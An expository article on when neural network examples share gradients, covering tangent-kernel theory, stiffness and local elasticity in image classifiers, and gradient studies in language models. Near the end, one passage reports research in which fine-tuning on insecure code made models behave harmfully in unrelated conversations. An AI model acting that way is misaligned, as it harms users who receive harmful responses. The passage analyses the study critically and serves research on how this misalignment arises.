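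GELU, a smooth activation that many language models use, also meets these conditions, but the constant depends on how sharply the activation bends. A softplus with a very sharp bend is almost a ReLU, so its gradients follow the square-root rule until the inputs are close enough for the width of the bend to matter.

### What the formula assumes

All these results concern output gradients, so they leave out the label and the error signal. They also assume a very wide network whose weights stay close to their random starting values, which theorists call lazy training. The network then behaves like a linear model whose fixed features are the output gradients at the start of training.

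Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide network stays close to the limiting kernel throughout training, for all inputs within a bounded region at once. The width they require grows as a power of the number of training examples. Their bound on the difference shrinks only as m^(−1/12), where m is the width, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes more than 4,000 times as many units. The actual difference may shrink much faster, but the proof guarantees little about networks of practical size.

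If lazy training described real networks, training would not change the similarity of two inputs, whatever the task. Bietti and Mairal note that lazy training does not explain why the early layers of image networks commonly learn filters that pick out useful features of the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore distinguishes the limiting kernel from the empirical tangent kernel, the table of dot products between the output gradients of chosen examples at the network's current parameters. Researchers can compute the empirical kernel at successive checkpoints to see how much the similarities change.

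### How the kernel changes as a network learns

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how the kernel changed during training for ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They treated each kernel as a list of numbers and defined the distance between two kernels as 1 minus their cosine similarity. The kernel changed rapidly for the first two or three epochs (passes through the training data), then slowly and at a steady rate. The same happened with a constant learning rate, so scheduled cuts in the learning rate cannot explain the slowdown.

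They then tested whether the changes were useful. They trained the network normally up to a chosen epoch, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and continued training. This freezes the kernel but still lets the model fit the data. Freezing after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error from freezing at the start. Freezing after 30 to 90 epochs, depending on the run, gave about the same error as 200 epochs of normal training. The similarities that matter for the task therefore emerge mostly in the first half of training, and the random initial kernel captures them poorly.

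The same experiments show that gradient similarities depend on the training run. Fort and colleagues copied a partly trained network and continued training the two copies on differently ordered batches. The final kernels differed more when the copies separated in the first few epochs than when they separated later. The same pair of images can therefore have different gradient similarities in two networks with the same architecture and training data.

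*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the kernel ever becomes fixed, using ResNet-20 and VGG-16, a larger convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. The early period of large changes ended within about 500 training steps for ResNet-20 and about 2,500 for VGG-16. Afterwards the kernel kept changing, but only within a narrow range of directions around its current one. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025), an earlier workshop paper on the same finding, reports that a network whose kernel keeps changing in this way is noticeably more accurate than one whose kernel is frozen soon after the early period.

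There is less evidence for transformers. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) followed the kernel of a vision transformer on ten fixed training points for 800 epochs. The pattern was visible by epoch 139 and looked unchanged from epoch 219 onwards. But ten points give only 45 pairs, and the evidence that the pattern was stable comes partly from comparing heatmaps by eye, which could have missed slow changes like those Zhou and colleagues measured.

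Fine-tuning may be closer to lazy training because it starts from a model that has already learned useful features. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable during fine-tuning for sufficiently wide networks, including transformer decoders, the type used in language models. If current models are wide enough, which the theorem does not establish, one could compute the output-gradient similarities once before fine-tuning and reuse them.

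Theory also gives a reason for the direction of the early change. *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) describes how the kernel becomes aligned with the function the network is learning. The paper shows that this alignment makes the training loss fall faster. It also predicts stronger alignment in deeper networks, which its experiments on ReLU networks confirm. An aligned kernel gives high similarity to inputs that need similar outputs, even when the raw inputs are far apart. In a classifier, the kernel should therefore group images by class.

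### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. It is a hard case for any claim that similar inputs have similar gradients, because the original and altered inputs usually look the same to a person, but the model's predictions for them are very different.

If an attacker changes each pixel of a medium-brightness image by up to 8 on a 0–255 scale, the vector of pixel values rotates by less than 4 degrees. In a wide, untrained two-layer ReLU network, the output gradients for the original and changed images would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. But the loss gradient also contains the error signal, which depends on the prediction.

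Suppose a ten-class classifier gives the original image a probability of 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. After the alteration, it gives 0.91 to one wrong class and 0.01 to each of the rest, including the correct one. With the correct label for both images, the two error signals have a cosine of 0.78, and the second is 14 times as long as the first. If the altered image instead has the predicted wrong class as its label, the cosine is −0.11. A tiny change of input can therefore make the loss gradient much larger and turn it well away from its original direction, even if the output gradient hardly changes.

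In a trained network, the output gradient must also change, because it includes the last layer's incoming activations, which determine the scores. The untrained network's figure of 0.99 is therefore too high for an adversarial pair whose predictions differ this much, unless the last-layer weights are very large.

The kernel formula shows how far training must move the parameters to separate the outputs of two nearby inputs. In lazy training, the difference that training creates between two outputs is at most the distance the parameters move times the distance between the two output gradients. For inputs 4 degrees apart, creating a difference of 1 requires a movement of at least 4.3 with ReLU and about 8.2 with softplus. The gap between the two activations widens at smaller angles, because the ReLU gradients converge more slowly as the inputs get closer. Reverdi and colleagues give robustness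 as a main reason for calculating Lipschitz constants, since a limit on how fast the output can change guarantees a distance within which no change to the input can change the prediction.

Such limits apply to functions in the limiting kernel's function space. Bietti and Mairal point out that real, finite-width networks lie outside this space, and suggest that this may be one source of their instability to adversarial changes. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) argues that two-layer networks in the tangent-kernel regime that fit noisy training labels remain vulnerable to adversarial inputs even when they predict well on ordinary ones.

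## Which examples share gradients in image classifiers

In an image classifier, two pictures from the same class usually have more similar gradients than two pictures from different classes. Researchers have confirmed this with several measures since 2019, though the similarity is often weak and changes considerably during training. The cause is harder to establish because two pictures of cats share both a label and visual features such as ears and fur. The label affects the gradient through the error signal and the visual features affect it through the activations, so either could align the gradients. Comparing measures that include both effects with measures that leave out the label helps separate the two.

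### Stiffness

In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) measured how a small gradient step on one image affects the loss on another. Sign stiffness is the average sign of the dot product of the two gradients, so it would be 1 if every step lowered the loss on the other image. Cosine stiffness is the average cosine of the angle between them. They found sign stiffness clearer for pairs from different classes and cosine stiffness more useful for pairs within a class.

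The experiments used small fully connected and convolutional networks, and a ResNet-20 without batch normalisation, trained on handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At several points in training, the weights were frozen and gradients were compared on a fixed sample, typically about 500 images, or 3,000 for CIFAR-100. The results were much the same for pairs of training images, pairs of held-out images and pairs with one of each.

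At the start of training, a gradient step on one image lowered the loss on other images in its class but had no consistent effect on images in other classes. Stiffness between classes then rose, while stiffness within classes stayed high. Once the network began to overfit, both fell towards zero, and a step on one image no longer reliably lowered the loss even on others in its class. Shrinking gradients cannot explain this fall, because the sign and cosine used to measure stiffness don't depend on gradient length.

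Fort and colleagues suggest that gradients are similar within classes early in training because the images share crude features, such as average colour. But labels alone could produce this similarity, since an untrained network's last-layer error signals are nearly the same for images with the same label and slightly opposed for images with different labels.

The results on CIFAR-100 are better evidence of shared features. Its 100 classes form 20 groups of related classes, but the ResNet-20 was trained on only the 100 fine labels. At about 60% test accuracy, pairs of images from different classes in the same group had noticeably higher stiffness than typical pairs from different classes. Stiffness also showed a weaker division between living and non-living things.

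Labels would tend to push the gradients of related classes apart. If the network gives two images the same probabilities p, the dot product of their last-layer error signals is |p|² − p_i − p_j, where i and j are their different labels. This product is strongly negative when the network splits most of its probability between those two classes. The extra alignment between related classes must therefore come from shared features, or from the network misclassifying both images as the same third class.

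Stiffness also fell as the distance between two images grew. Fort and colleagues defined distance as 1 minus the cosine of the two images' pixel values, and compared only images in the same class, so the labels never differed. They fitted a straight line to the data and called the distance at which the line reached zero the dynamical critical length. This length shrank during training, so each step helped a smaller neighbourhood of images. It was also shorter at higher learning rates, even among networks with the same training loss.

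### Local elasticity

He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, looked at changes in predictions instead of losses. For a network f with one output, a training step on x changes the weights from w to w⁺, and the relative change at another input x′ is

S(x, x′) = |f(x′, w⁺) − f(x′, w)| / |f(x, w⁺) − f(x, w)|.

A network is locally elastic if this ratio is large for similar inputs and falls gradually as x′ moves away from x. The label of x′ is not in the formula, and for a small step the error signal of x cancels. To first order, S is the absolute value of k(x, x′), the label-free measure of Charpiat and colleagues. Labels can therefore affect S only through the weights from earlier training.

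Linear classifiers lack this property. For f(x) = w·x + b, the ratio of the prediction change at x′ to the change at x is |x·x′ + 1| / (|x|² + 1), which can grow as x′ moves away from x. With one input dimension, a gradient step at x = 1 changes the prediction at x′ = 10 by 5.5 times as much as the prediction at x. For a two-layer ReLU network with random weights, He and Su derive nearly the same expression, multiplied by the fraction of x's active units that x′ also activates. This fraction falls as the inputs move apart, as in the tangent kernel.

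One experiment used points along two intertwined rings, with one ring per class. The correlation between relative change and distance along the ring was −0.97 in a ReLU network and −0.48 in a linear network of the same size. On another artificial shape, the correlations were −0.92 and −0.14.

Their test on photographs gave a less consistent result. They took ResNet-152, a large network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and made single training steps on 50 pictures of tabby cats. Predictions for tiger cats changed significantly more than those for warplanes (rank test, p = 0.0007). In one example, the warplane was closer to the tabby in pixel distance (511 against 854), but its prediction changed about one-fifteenth as much. However, the average relative change was larger for warplanes (6.6) than for tiger cats (4.4). A few extreme ratios could raise an average without much affecting a rank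 test, but they do not reconcile the two results.

### Finding classes that the labels had merged

To separate the effect of features from that of labels, He and Su also gave 1,000 images from two classes, such as 5s and 8s, the same label and trained a network to distinguish them from 1,000 images of other classes. During training, they recorded how a step on each image changed the predictions for the others. They then used K-means clustering to split the 1,000 relabeled images into two groups based on these changes. Because these images all had the same label, any success in recovering the original classes had to come from the images themselves.

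The table gives the average accuracy over six pairs of classes, where 50% is chance. The network rows use a version of the measure that approximates the dot product of output gradients, with a squared-error loss.

| Basis for grouping | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 60.4% | 51.4% |
| Linear network | 60.5% | 51.4% |
| Two-layer ReLU network, random weights | 60.4% | – |
| Two-layer ReLU network, trained | 69.6% | 52.1% |
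| Convolutional network, trained | 80.9% | – |
| Activations of a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet | 86.1% | – |

On digits, output gradients reflected differences that the labels did not mark, but only after training. With random weights, they did no better than pixels. A form of embedding similarity did better on average than any gradient measure. On CIFAR-10 there was little effect. The relative change S did somewhat better there, at 55.5% against 53.6% for a linear network, and its best result for any pair was 63%.

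The result also depended on which images the network had to reject. The network separated 5s from 8s with 71% accuracy when the other class contained 3s and 9s, but with only 50% to 54% accuracy for five other choices. The paper's explanation is that 9s resemble 5s and 3s resemble 8s, so rejecting them requires detailed features of both 5s and 8s. Labels therefore still determine which visual differences the network needs to learn.

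### When local elasticity appears

Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, found that the original measure does not extend well to classifiers with several outputs. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, and computed S from the network's predicted probabilities. S did not clearly separate same-class pairs from different-class pairs.

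A revised version of the measure replaces the change in output with the KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Under this version, a step on one image always affected its own class more than the others. The effect within a class stayed fairly constant during training, while the effect on other classes kept falling. These results support the original claim, but they cover only 20 images from each of the three classes that the network recognised best in each dataset.

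The steady fall differs from the early rise in stiffness between classes that Fort and colleagues saw. The two measures can disagree because the KL version is never negative and counts both harmful and helpful changes.

Dan and colleagues found a different pattern for regression, where the network predicts a number. In a five-layer network trained on artificial data, the original measure S started low, rose quickly while the error was falling fastest, and then stayed high. The influence of each step was therefore most local early in training.

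In *Neurashed*, Su (2021) applied a version of S based on all the class scores to a trained VGG-19 network on ImageNet. Images of similar animals, such as leopards and tigers, affected each other more than images of dissimilar ones, such as leopards and brown bears. Su explains this with a simplified model in which each image activates a path of features and a training step strengthens that path. Tigers share more of the leopard's path than bears do. The model illustrates how shared features could produce this result, but it does not test whether real networks work this way.

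### Stability bounds

Local elasticity also led to a theoretical guarantee about performance on new data. The standard approach, uniform stability, limits how much removing any training example can change the loss on any other example. It uses a single limit for all pairs, so the worst pair determines the guarantee. Deng, He and Su (2020), in *Toward Better Generalization Bounds with Locally Elastic Stability*, let the limit depend on the pair:

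|change in loss on z after removing z_i| ≤ β(z_i, z)/m,

where m is the number of training examples. Their bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss on new data then depends mainly on the average of β over z, for the training example where this average is largest.

These sensitivities were estimated for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, treating all layers but the last as fixed, by taking the dot product of two loss gradients and adjusting for the curvature of the loss. The largest sensitivity for any pair was 3.05, while the largest average for any training image was 0.02. Removing an image of a plane from the training set changed the loss on other planes about seven times as much as the loss on cats.

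A sevenfold difference can arise without learned features. If a model gives ten classes equal probabilities, the dot product of two examples' error signals is 0.9 when their labels match and −0.1 when they differ, a ninefold difference in magnitude. A ResNet-18 with random weights in all but the last layer also showed the class pattern. But a linear classifier trained on the same labels did not, so shared labels alone are not enough to produce it.

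The bound holds only for sufficiently large m, and it includes the highest possible loss, M, which Deng and colleagues say is typically very large for neural networks. At 95% confidence and large m, it is tighter than the uniform bound only if the worst-case value of β exceeds about 0.9M. Their limits on β for stochastic gradient descent (ordinary training on randomly drawn examples) depend on the greatest possible gradient length for each example and contain no term for how similar two examples are. The theory therefore doesn't prove that influence is local, though it allows for it.

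### Grouping by assigned label and by true class

A more direct way to separate the effects of labels and features is to compute the gradient an image would have with a different label. Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, studied scaled versions of these gradients. For each pair of true class and assigned label, he averaged them over the images in that class and examined which averages were close together.

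Early in training on ImageNet, the averages grouped by assigned label, so a cat labelled "truck" resembled a dog labelled "truck". Later they grouped by true class, so a cat labelled "truck" resembled a cat labelled "ship". The change came around epoch 18 for ResNet-50 and epoch 10 for VGG-16. *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) describes the same shift for individual layers, from grouping by output at the start to grouping by class at the end.

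The last layer's error signals explain the early grouping by assigned label. When the network gives all classes about equal probability, the error signal depends almost entirely on the assigned label. Once the network confidently recognises cats and dogs, the error signals of two cats with different wrong labels have a cosine of about 0.5, as do those of a cat and a dog with the same wrong label. The later grouping by true class must therefore come from the activations, which are more similar for two cats than for a cat and a dog.

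In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, Papyan (2020) found that a class's average gradient in one layer is approximately the outer product of its average activations and its average error signal. The cosine between two classes' average gradients is therefore roughly a product of two cosines, as it is for single examples. He also found that the classes' average activations become closer to orthogonal in deeper layers, which would make their average gradients nearly orthogonal too, regardless of their error signals.

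Classes that the network confuses are an exception. Diao, Yao and Jiang (2022), in *Class Interference of Deep Neural Networks*, trained VGG-19 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that both networks confused cats and dogs more than any other pair of classes. VGG-19 recognised 86.7% of cats and 90.0% of dogs, compared with 96.5% of ships. When the researchers moved the trained parameters along each class's average gradient, steps that lowered the loss on dogs raised it on cats, and steps that lowered the loss on cars raised it on trucks.

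Here, visual similarity makes the gradients oppose each other. Cats and dogs produce similar activations, and much of the network's remaining error on each class comes from assigning probability to the other. This may also explain why related classes instead helped each other on CIFAR-100, where the network had only 60% accuracy and its mistakes were probably spread over many more classes.

### Recent measurements

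Most studies that compare gradients pair by pair use small datasets. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, call such comparisons highly memory-intensive and instead compare each image's last-layer gradient with the last layer's weights. This added about 2.5 seconds per epoch when training a vision transformer on ImageNet. The dot product of the negative gradient with the weights equals the correct class's score minus the probability-weighted average of all class scores. This dot product shows how well the network's scores agree with an image's label. However, two images can both align with the weights and still have unrelated gradients.

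*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) found that in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradients of same-class images was only 0.10 to 0.20, depending on the class. The paper also tested networks trained on "unlearnable" images, which contain faint patterns tied to their labels so that a network learns the patterns instead of the pictures. On the original images, these networks had within-class cosines of 0.27 to 0.73.

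High gradient similarity within a class does not show that a network has learned useful features. Across five methods of making such patterns, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.32 to 0.68 as accuracy on the original training images fell from 31% to 11%, which is close to chance. The paper attributes this to the networks capturing less of the variety among images. A simpler explanation is that a network that gets most images wrong has large errors that depend heavily on the label, which all images in a class share, whereas an accurate network's remaining errors differ more from image to image.

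Another of its tests compared the average gradient of a batch of original images with that of the same images after adding the patterns, which barely changed the images and left their labels the same. Before training, the cosine was between 0.62 and 0.73 for all eight methods. After ten epochs of training on the altered images, it was between −0.09 and 0.01, having fluctuated widely during training. By then the networks had probably fitted the altered images, so the gradients for those images were small, which could account for part of the drop. Still, two images that look nearly the same to a person and have the same label can have unrelated gradients if the network relies on a pattern that only one of them contains.

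## Which examples share gradients in language models

Form and content are easier to vary separately in text than in photographs. Researchers can translate a page and keep its meaning, or keep a question and ask for a different kind of answer, and then compare how much each change affects the gradient. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, and their results seem to conflict. One found that gradients increasingly reflect meaning as models become more capable. Another found that gradients reflect the format of the answer and almost nothing of the task in models of every size tested. A third found little relation between gradients and meaning.

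### Translated and damaged web pages

Kazdan and colleagues took 1,000 pages from a deduplicated collection of educational web text, cut each to at most 2,000 tokens, and rewrote it in six ways. Three of the rewrites translated the page into Chinese, French or German. The others changed about 5% of the characters at random, deleted about 5% of the words, or capitalised every other letter. For each model, they computed the gradient of the loss, averaged over every token of the text, with respect to all the parameters. They then compared the raw cosine of the gradients for a page and its rewritten version with that for two unrelated English pages.

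In smaller and weaker models, for several kinds of rewriting, the cosine similarity between the gradients of a page and its rewritten version was no higher than between those of unrelated pages, and sometimes lower. Two English pages on different subjects could have more similar gradients than a page and its translation. Kazdan and colleagues conclude that surface features such as language and capitalisation dominate the gradient in these models. In more capable models, a page's gradient was consistently closer to those of its rewritten versions than to those of unrelated pages.

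They also measured AUC throughout training. AUC is the probability that a rewritten pair has a higher cosine than an unrelated pair, and it is 0.5 when the cosine does not distinguish the two. It stayed near 0.5 early in training and then rose, and larger models of the same family reached any given value in fewer steps.

A high AUC shows that gradients can distinguish translations from unrelated pages, but it does not show that translations are effective duplicates or that a model learns the same thing from both versions. Suppose pairs of unrelated pages have cosines of about 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and translated pairs have cosines of about 0.40 with the same spread. The AUC would be above 0.99, but a cosine of 0.40 is far from the value near 1 that defines effective duplicates.

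The choice of baseline also matters, because the unrelated pages were both in English. A translation could score higher than these pages only if shared meaning affected gradient similarity more than shared language did. A small model's gradients might reflect a good deal of meaning and still fail this test. The damaged English versions keep most of the original words, so they could score well even if meaning contributed nothing. The translations are the cleaner test, though even they may share names and numbers with the original.

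### How much of the gradient comes from meaning

To turn these comparisons into a prediction about training, Kazdan and colleagues use their three-part model of a document's gradient:

g(x) = μ + δ_z + ξ_x.

Here μ is the shared average, δ_z the part due to the meaning z, and ξ_x the part due to wording and format. Their measure of sensitivity to meaning, ρ, is the share of the centred gradient's squared length that comes from meaning:

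ρ = E|δ_z|² / E|g(x) − μ|²,

where E stands for an average over documents. If the wording parts of two versions are unrelated, the centred cosine of the two versions is about ρ, and that of two unrelated documents is about 0.

Raw cosines also contain μ, but one can convert them. If s₁ is the raw cosine for two versions of a document and s₀ the raw cosine for unrelated documents, the model implies

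ρ ≈ (s₁ − s₀)/(1 − s₀).

The invented cosines of 0.40 and 0.30 give a ρ of 0.14. For the small models whose translations scored below the baseline, the formula gives a negative ρ, which is impossible for a share of squared length. The three-part model fails there because it has no separate part for the language two English pages share. Comparing an English page with an unrelated French one would give a fairer baseline for French translations.

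The model also predicts how much a corpus is worth when many of its documents repeat one another's meaning. Suppose a model trains on n documents whose meanings come evenly from K possibilities, and let σ² be the average squared length of a centred gradient. If all the documents were independent, the average of their centred gradients would have an expected squared length of σ²/n. But any two documents share a meaning with probability 1/K, and each pair that does so has an expected dot product of ρσ². Adding up all the pairs gives

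(σ²/n) × (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K).

This is the value that a smaller number of independent documents would give, namely

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K).

The table shows this effective sample size for a corpus with one million distinct meanings.

| Documents in the corpus | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.91 million | 0.67 million | 0.53 million |
| 10 million | 5.0 million | 1.7 million | 1.0 million |
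| 100 million | 9.1 million | 2.0 million | 1.1 million |

The effective number of documents never exceeds K/ρ, no matter how many the corpus contains. If ρ rises as models improve, the same corpus has a smaller effective number of documents for a better model.

Kazdan and colleagues lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognise duplicates in meaning, so they tested the idea with exact copies. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Small models trained about as well on a small pool as on fresh data, but repetition raised the loss more and more as models grew. A formula with three fitted constants predicted the final losses with an average error of 0.77%. An exact copy has a gradient cosine of 1 with its original in every model, however sensitive the model is to meaning. The experiment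 therefore measures how repetition affects loss, but not how far a translation counts as a repetition.

How often this matters depends on how many near-duplicates a corpus contains. Kazdan and colleagues took samples of 10,000 to 100 million pages and measured each page's embedding similarity to its nearest neighbour. In small samples, the gap between this similarity and 1 shrank at a steady, predictable rate as the sample grew. Above about 10 million pages, it shrank much faster. In a corpus of 44 million pages written by language models, this faster shrinking began at a sample size about ten times smaller. These neighbours have similar embeddings, but the study did not check whether they also have similar gradients.

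### Finding the original of a paraphrase

Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, tested whether the gradient of a paraphrase is closer to that of its original than to those of similar-looking examples. They took 988 pairs of prompts and answers from the fine-tuning data of a 1.2-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase both the prompt and the answer. They then computed the cosine similarity between each paraphrase's gradient and the gradients of five candidates, which were the original and four examples found by a BM25 search for shared words. Random guessing would pick the original 20% of the time.

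Comparing gradients over all parameters identified the original 99.3% of the time. In some of the few failures, the paraphrasing model had followed an instruction instead of rewording it, for example by translating a German sentence when given a request to translate it.

This near-perfect score does not show that the gradients matched by meaning, because the gradient of the input embedding layer alone scored equally well (99.3%), and only shared tokens contribute to similarity in that layer. A paraphrase keeps many of the original's words. In the paper's example, "Can brain cells move?" became "Are brain cells capable of moving?" The rival candidates also shared words with the paraphrase, but probably far fewer than the original did.

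In a harder version of the test, the fine-tuned model wrote its own answer to the paraphrased prompt. Accuracy fell to 21.8%, which is within one and a half standard errors of chance. The median answer was 369 tokens long and the median prompt 21, so the new answer typically replaced most of the text. It may also have differed from the original in content, so the drop could reflect a change in meaning as well as wording.

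Some parts of the network did a little better than the whole. Hinterleitner and colleagues added layer components one at a time, each time choosing the one that improved accuracy most, and reached about 36% on the harder test. They measured this accuracy on the same examples they used to choose the components, so it would probably be lower on new examples. Single components of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, averaged 24% to 26%. The value matrices in the attention layers, which move information between tokens, averaged 20%.

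### Five tasks in seven answer formats

Most benchmarks use a single format. Knowledge questions are usually multiple-choice, for example, so high gradient similarity between two such benchmarks could come from either the knowledge or the format. Kim and colleagues separated the two by writing the same questions in several formats. They used five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), school arithmetic (GSM8K), science (ARC-Challenge) and predicting the output of code (CRUXEval).

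The seven answer formats formed three classes. True/False and Yes/No require a judgement, and A–D, a–d, W–Z and 1–4 require a choice among four options. The third class contained only answers written in JSON, a notation for structured data. Combining each format with each benchmark gave 35 datasets of 64 examples each.

The loss covered only the answer tokens, as is usual in fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues left out the gradients of the embedding and output layers so that shared answer tokens could not produce similarity there. They then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of examples from two datasets.

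These averages need a correction before one can compare them, because some datasets have noisier gradients than others. Kim and colleagues model each gradient, scaled to length 1, as a direction common to its dataset plus independent noise. Let c_A be the average cosine between two examples within dataset A, and c_B the same for B. If the model holds, the expected cosine between an example from A and one from B is

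√(c_A c_B) × cos(μ_A, μ_B),

where μ_A and μ_B are the common directions. Dividing the measured average by √(c_A c_B) leaves the cosine between the common directions. For example, suppose two examples from the same dataset have an average cosine of 0.10, and examples from different datasets have an average of 0.04. The corrected cosine is 0.04/0.10, or 0.4. It describes what the datasets have in common, and the cosine of any two particular examples could be much lower.

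The corrected cosine was near 0.4 for datasets with the same class of format but different tasks. It was near 0 for datasets with the same task but different classes of format, about the same as for datasets that shared neither. The 280 pairs that shared neither averaged −0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.008, so Kim and colleagues treat anything within 0.02 of zero as no alignment.

The result held in eight models from four families, with between 1 billion and 13 billion parameters. It also held in ten checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo, an open model, the first after only a billion tokens. Ten checkpoints of Pythia, another open family, gave the same order, as did OLMo at four stages before and after fine-tuning. A model that has read only a billion tokens can answer few of these questions, so most of its error probably comes from failing to produce the right kind of answer. Image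 classifiers also group gradients by assigned label early in training, but they later group them by true class. Kim and colleagues found no such shift in the language models.

A cosine near zero means that, on average, a small training step on arithmetic questions in True/False form would barely reduce the loss on the same benchmark in multiple-choice form, at least through the parameters that Kim and colleagues measured. A long training run could still have a larger effect, because the gradients change as the model learns.

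The design tests whether different questions that exercise the same ability have similar gradients. It is less informative about the meaning of individual questions. Even if two datasets contain the same 64 questions in different formats, only 64 of the 4,096 pairs of examples compare a question with itself. If each of those pairs had a cosine of 0.3 and all the others had 0, the average before correction would be about 0.005. A question could therefore have a recognisably similar gradient in two formats with little effect on the study's results.

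### What the LESS method selected

Kim and colleagues also checked whether data selected by a gradient method favored particular answer formats. The method, LESS, ranks fine-tuning examples by how closely their gradients match those of sample questions from a target task. Xia and colleagues, who developed LESS, interpreted these matches as examples of the reasoning that the target requires. They released the top 5% of a pool of 270,679 examples for each of three targets. Kim and colleagues sorted these selections by answer format with a rule-based classifier, which agreed with hand labels on 27 of 30 examples.

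Answers in the target's format were more common in each selection than in the pool. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common. For BBH's reasoning puzzles, chain-of-thought answers, which include the reasoning before the result, were 2.4 times as common. For TydiQA, a set of questions in many languages, short answers were 1.9 times as common. The pattern was stable across the three random seeds that Xia and colleagues released.

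Only 0.9% of the pool had option-letter answers, so even at 3.7 times that share they made up about 3% of the MMLU selection. Long answers fell from 68% of the pool to about 14% of the selection, which consisted mostly of short answers, yes/no answers and chains of thought. The clearest effect for MMLU was this much smaller share of long answers. It fits a preference for format, but it could happen without the method detecting multiple choice specifically. For TydiQA, by contrast, nearly half of the selected examples had the target's format.

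One of the figures also depends on the classifier, which labelled only 6% of a source made up of chain-of-thought examples as chain of thought and counted most of the rest as long answers. When Kim and colleagues relabelled the entire source as chain of thought, the enrichment for BBH fell from 2.4 times to 1.7 times.

Task and format vary independently in the 35 datasets but not in the pool, so an example with an option-letter answer may have been selected for its format or because it tests knowledge as MMLU does. Kim and colleagues note that training on data in the target's format often improves benchmark scores, but they object to treating the matches as evidence of shared reasoning.

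### Sentence pairs and retrieved examples

In *GRADIENTSPACE*, a paper on grouping fine-tuning data by gradient, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) calculated the cosine between sentence embeddings and the cosine between LoRA gradients in Llama-2-7B for 500 sentence pairs from a standard test of similarity in meaning. They plotted the two cosines against each other and found poor correlation, which they take as evidence that examples with similar meanings can teach a model different things.

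This is weak evidence, although the conclusion may be right. The paper gives no correlation coefficient, so readers cannot compare its result with those of other studies. The inputs were plain sentences without labels, and the paper does not specify what the model was supposed to predict when the gradients were computed. It also does not name the encoder that produced its "input embeddings". If these are averages of the model's own word vectors, they measure shared words at least as much as shared meaning. Because sentences are short, each gradient also averages over few tokens and depends heavily on those particular tokens.

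*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares the training examples that gradients retrieve for a test question with those that share words with it or produce similar activations inside the model. In one case, the examples retrieved by gradient had no direct relation to the question, while those retrieved by activation loosely belonged to the same category of task. In another, neither set had any apparent relation to the question. These are readings of individual cases, not a count of how often each result occurs, and a training example can affect a model's answer without resembling the question.

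### The same code under two prompts

While Kim and colleagues changed the answers and kept the questions, Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, used two datasets with different questions and identical answers, all of them computer code containing security flaws. In the plain version, the user asks for a program. In the educational version, the user deliberately asks for flawed code, for instance to test a security scanner. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning on the plain version made models behave harmfully in unrelated conversations, while fine-tuning on the educational version did not.

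Giordani computed gradients for 400 examples of each kind in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, using one weight matrix of 26 million parameters in the last attention layer. Gradients from examples of the same kind were often similar, while gradients from examples of different kinds were often orthogonal or had negative cosine similarity. Giordani concludes that the model responds to the intent behind a request, and that training on the two kinds would push it in different and possibly opposing directions.

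The negative values come from the centring and do not show opposition. Giordani calculated the cosine between every pair of examples and then subtracted the average of each column. Suppose the raw cosines average 0.8 within each set and 0.7 between the sets. The columns then average 0.75, so the centred values average +0.05 within a set and −0.05 between sets. With two sets of equal size, the centred values between sets are negative on average whenever the raw cosines are lower on average between sets than within them, even if all the raw cosines are high. Centring the gradients themselves has the same effect, because it makes the two sets' average gradients exact opposites.

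The gradients of the two sets still differ systematically even though the answers are the same. Intent is one possible reason, but the prompts also differ in wording. The educational prompts in the paper's examples all end with the same two-sentence note about legitimate purposes. One of them is about 50 words long, while its plain counterpart is about 20. Repeating the same note could make the educational examples resemble one another regardless of what the note says. Giordani argues that the prompts are comparable in length and format, but cautions in an appendix that structural differences between the datasets could drive the effect. One could test this by adding an equally repetitive but irrelevant note to the plain prompts.

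### Why the results differ

The sharpest conflict is between the study of translated pages and the study of answer formats. Their designs differ in several ways at once.

| | Kazdan and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the loss | The whole text, up to 2,000 tokens | The answer only |
| Examples with related content | A page and its own translation or damaged copy | Mostly different questions from one benchmark |
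| What changes | Language, spelling, missing words or capitals | The kind of answer |
| Similarity measure | Raw cosine, compared with unrelated pages | Average cosine between datasets, corrected for noise |

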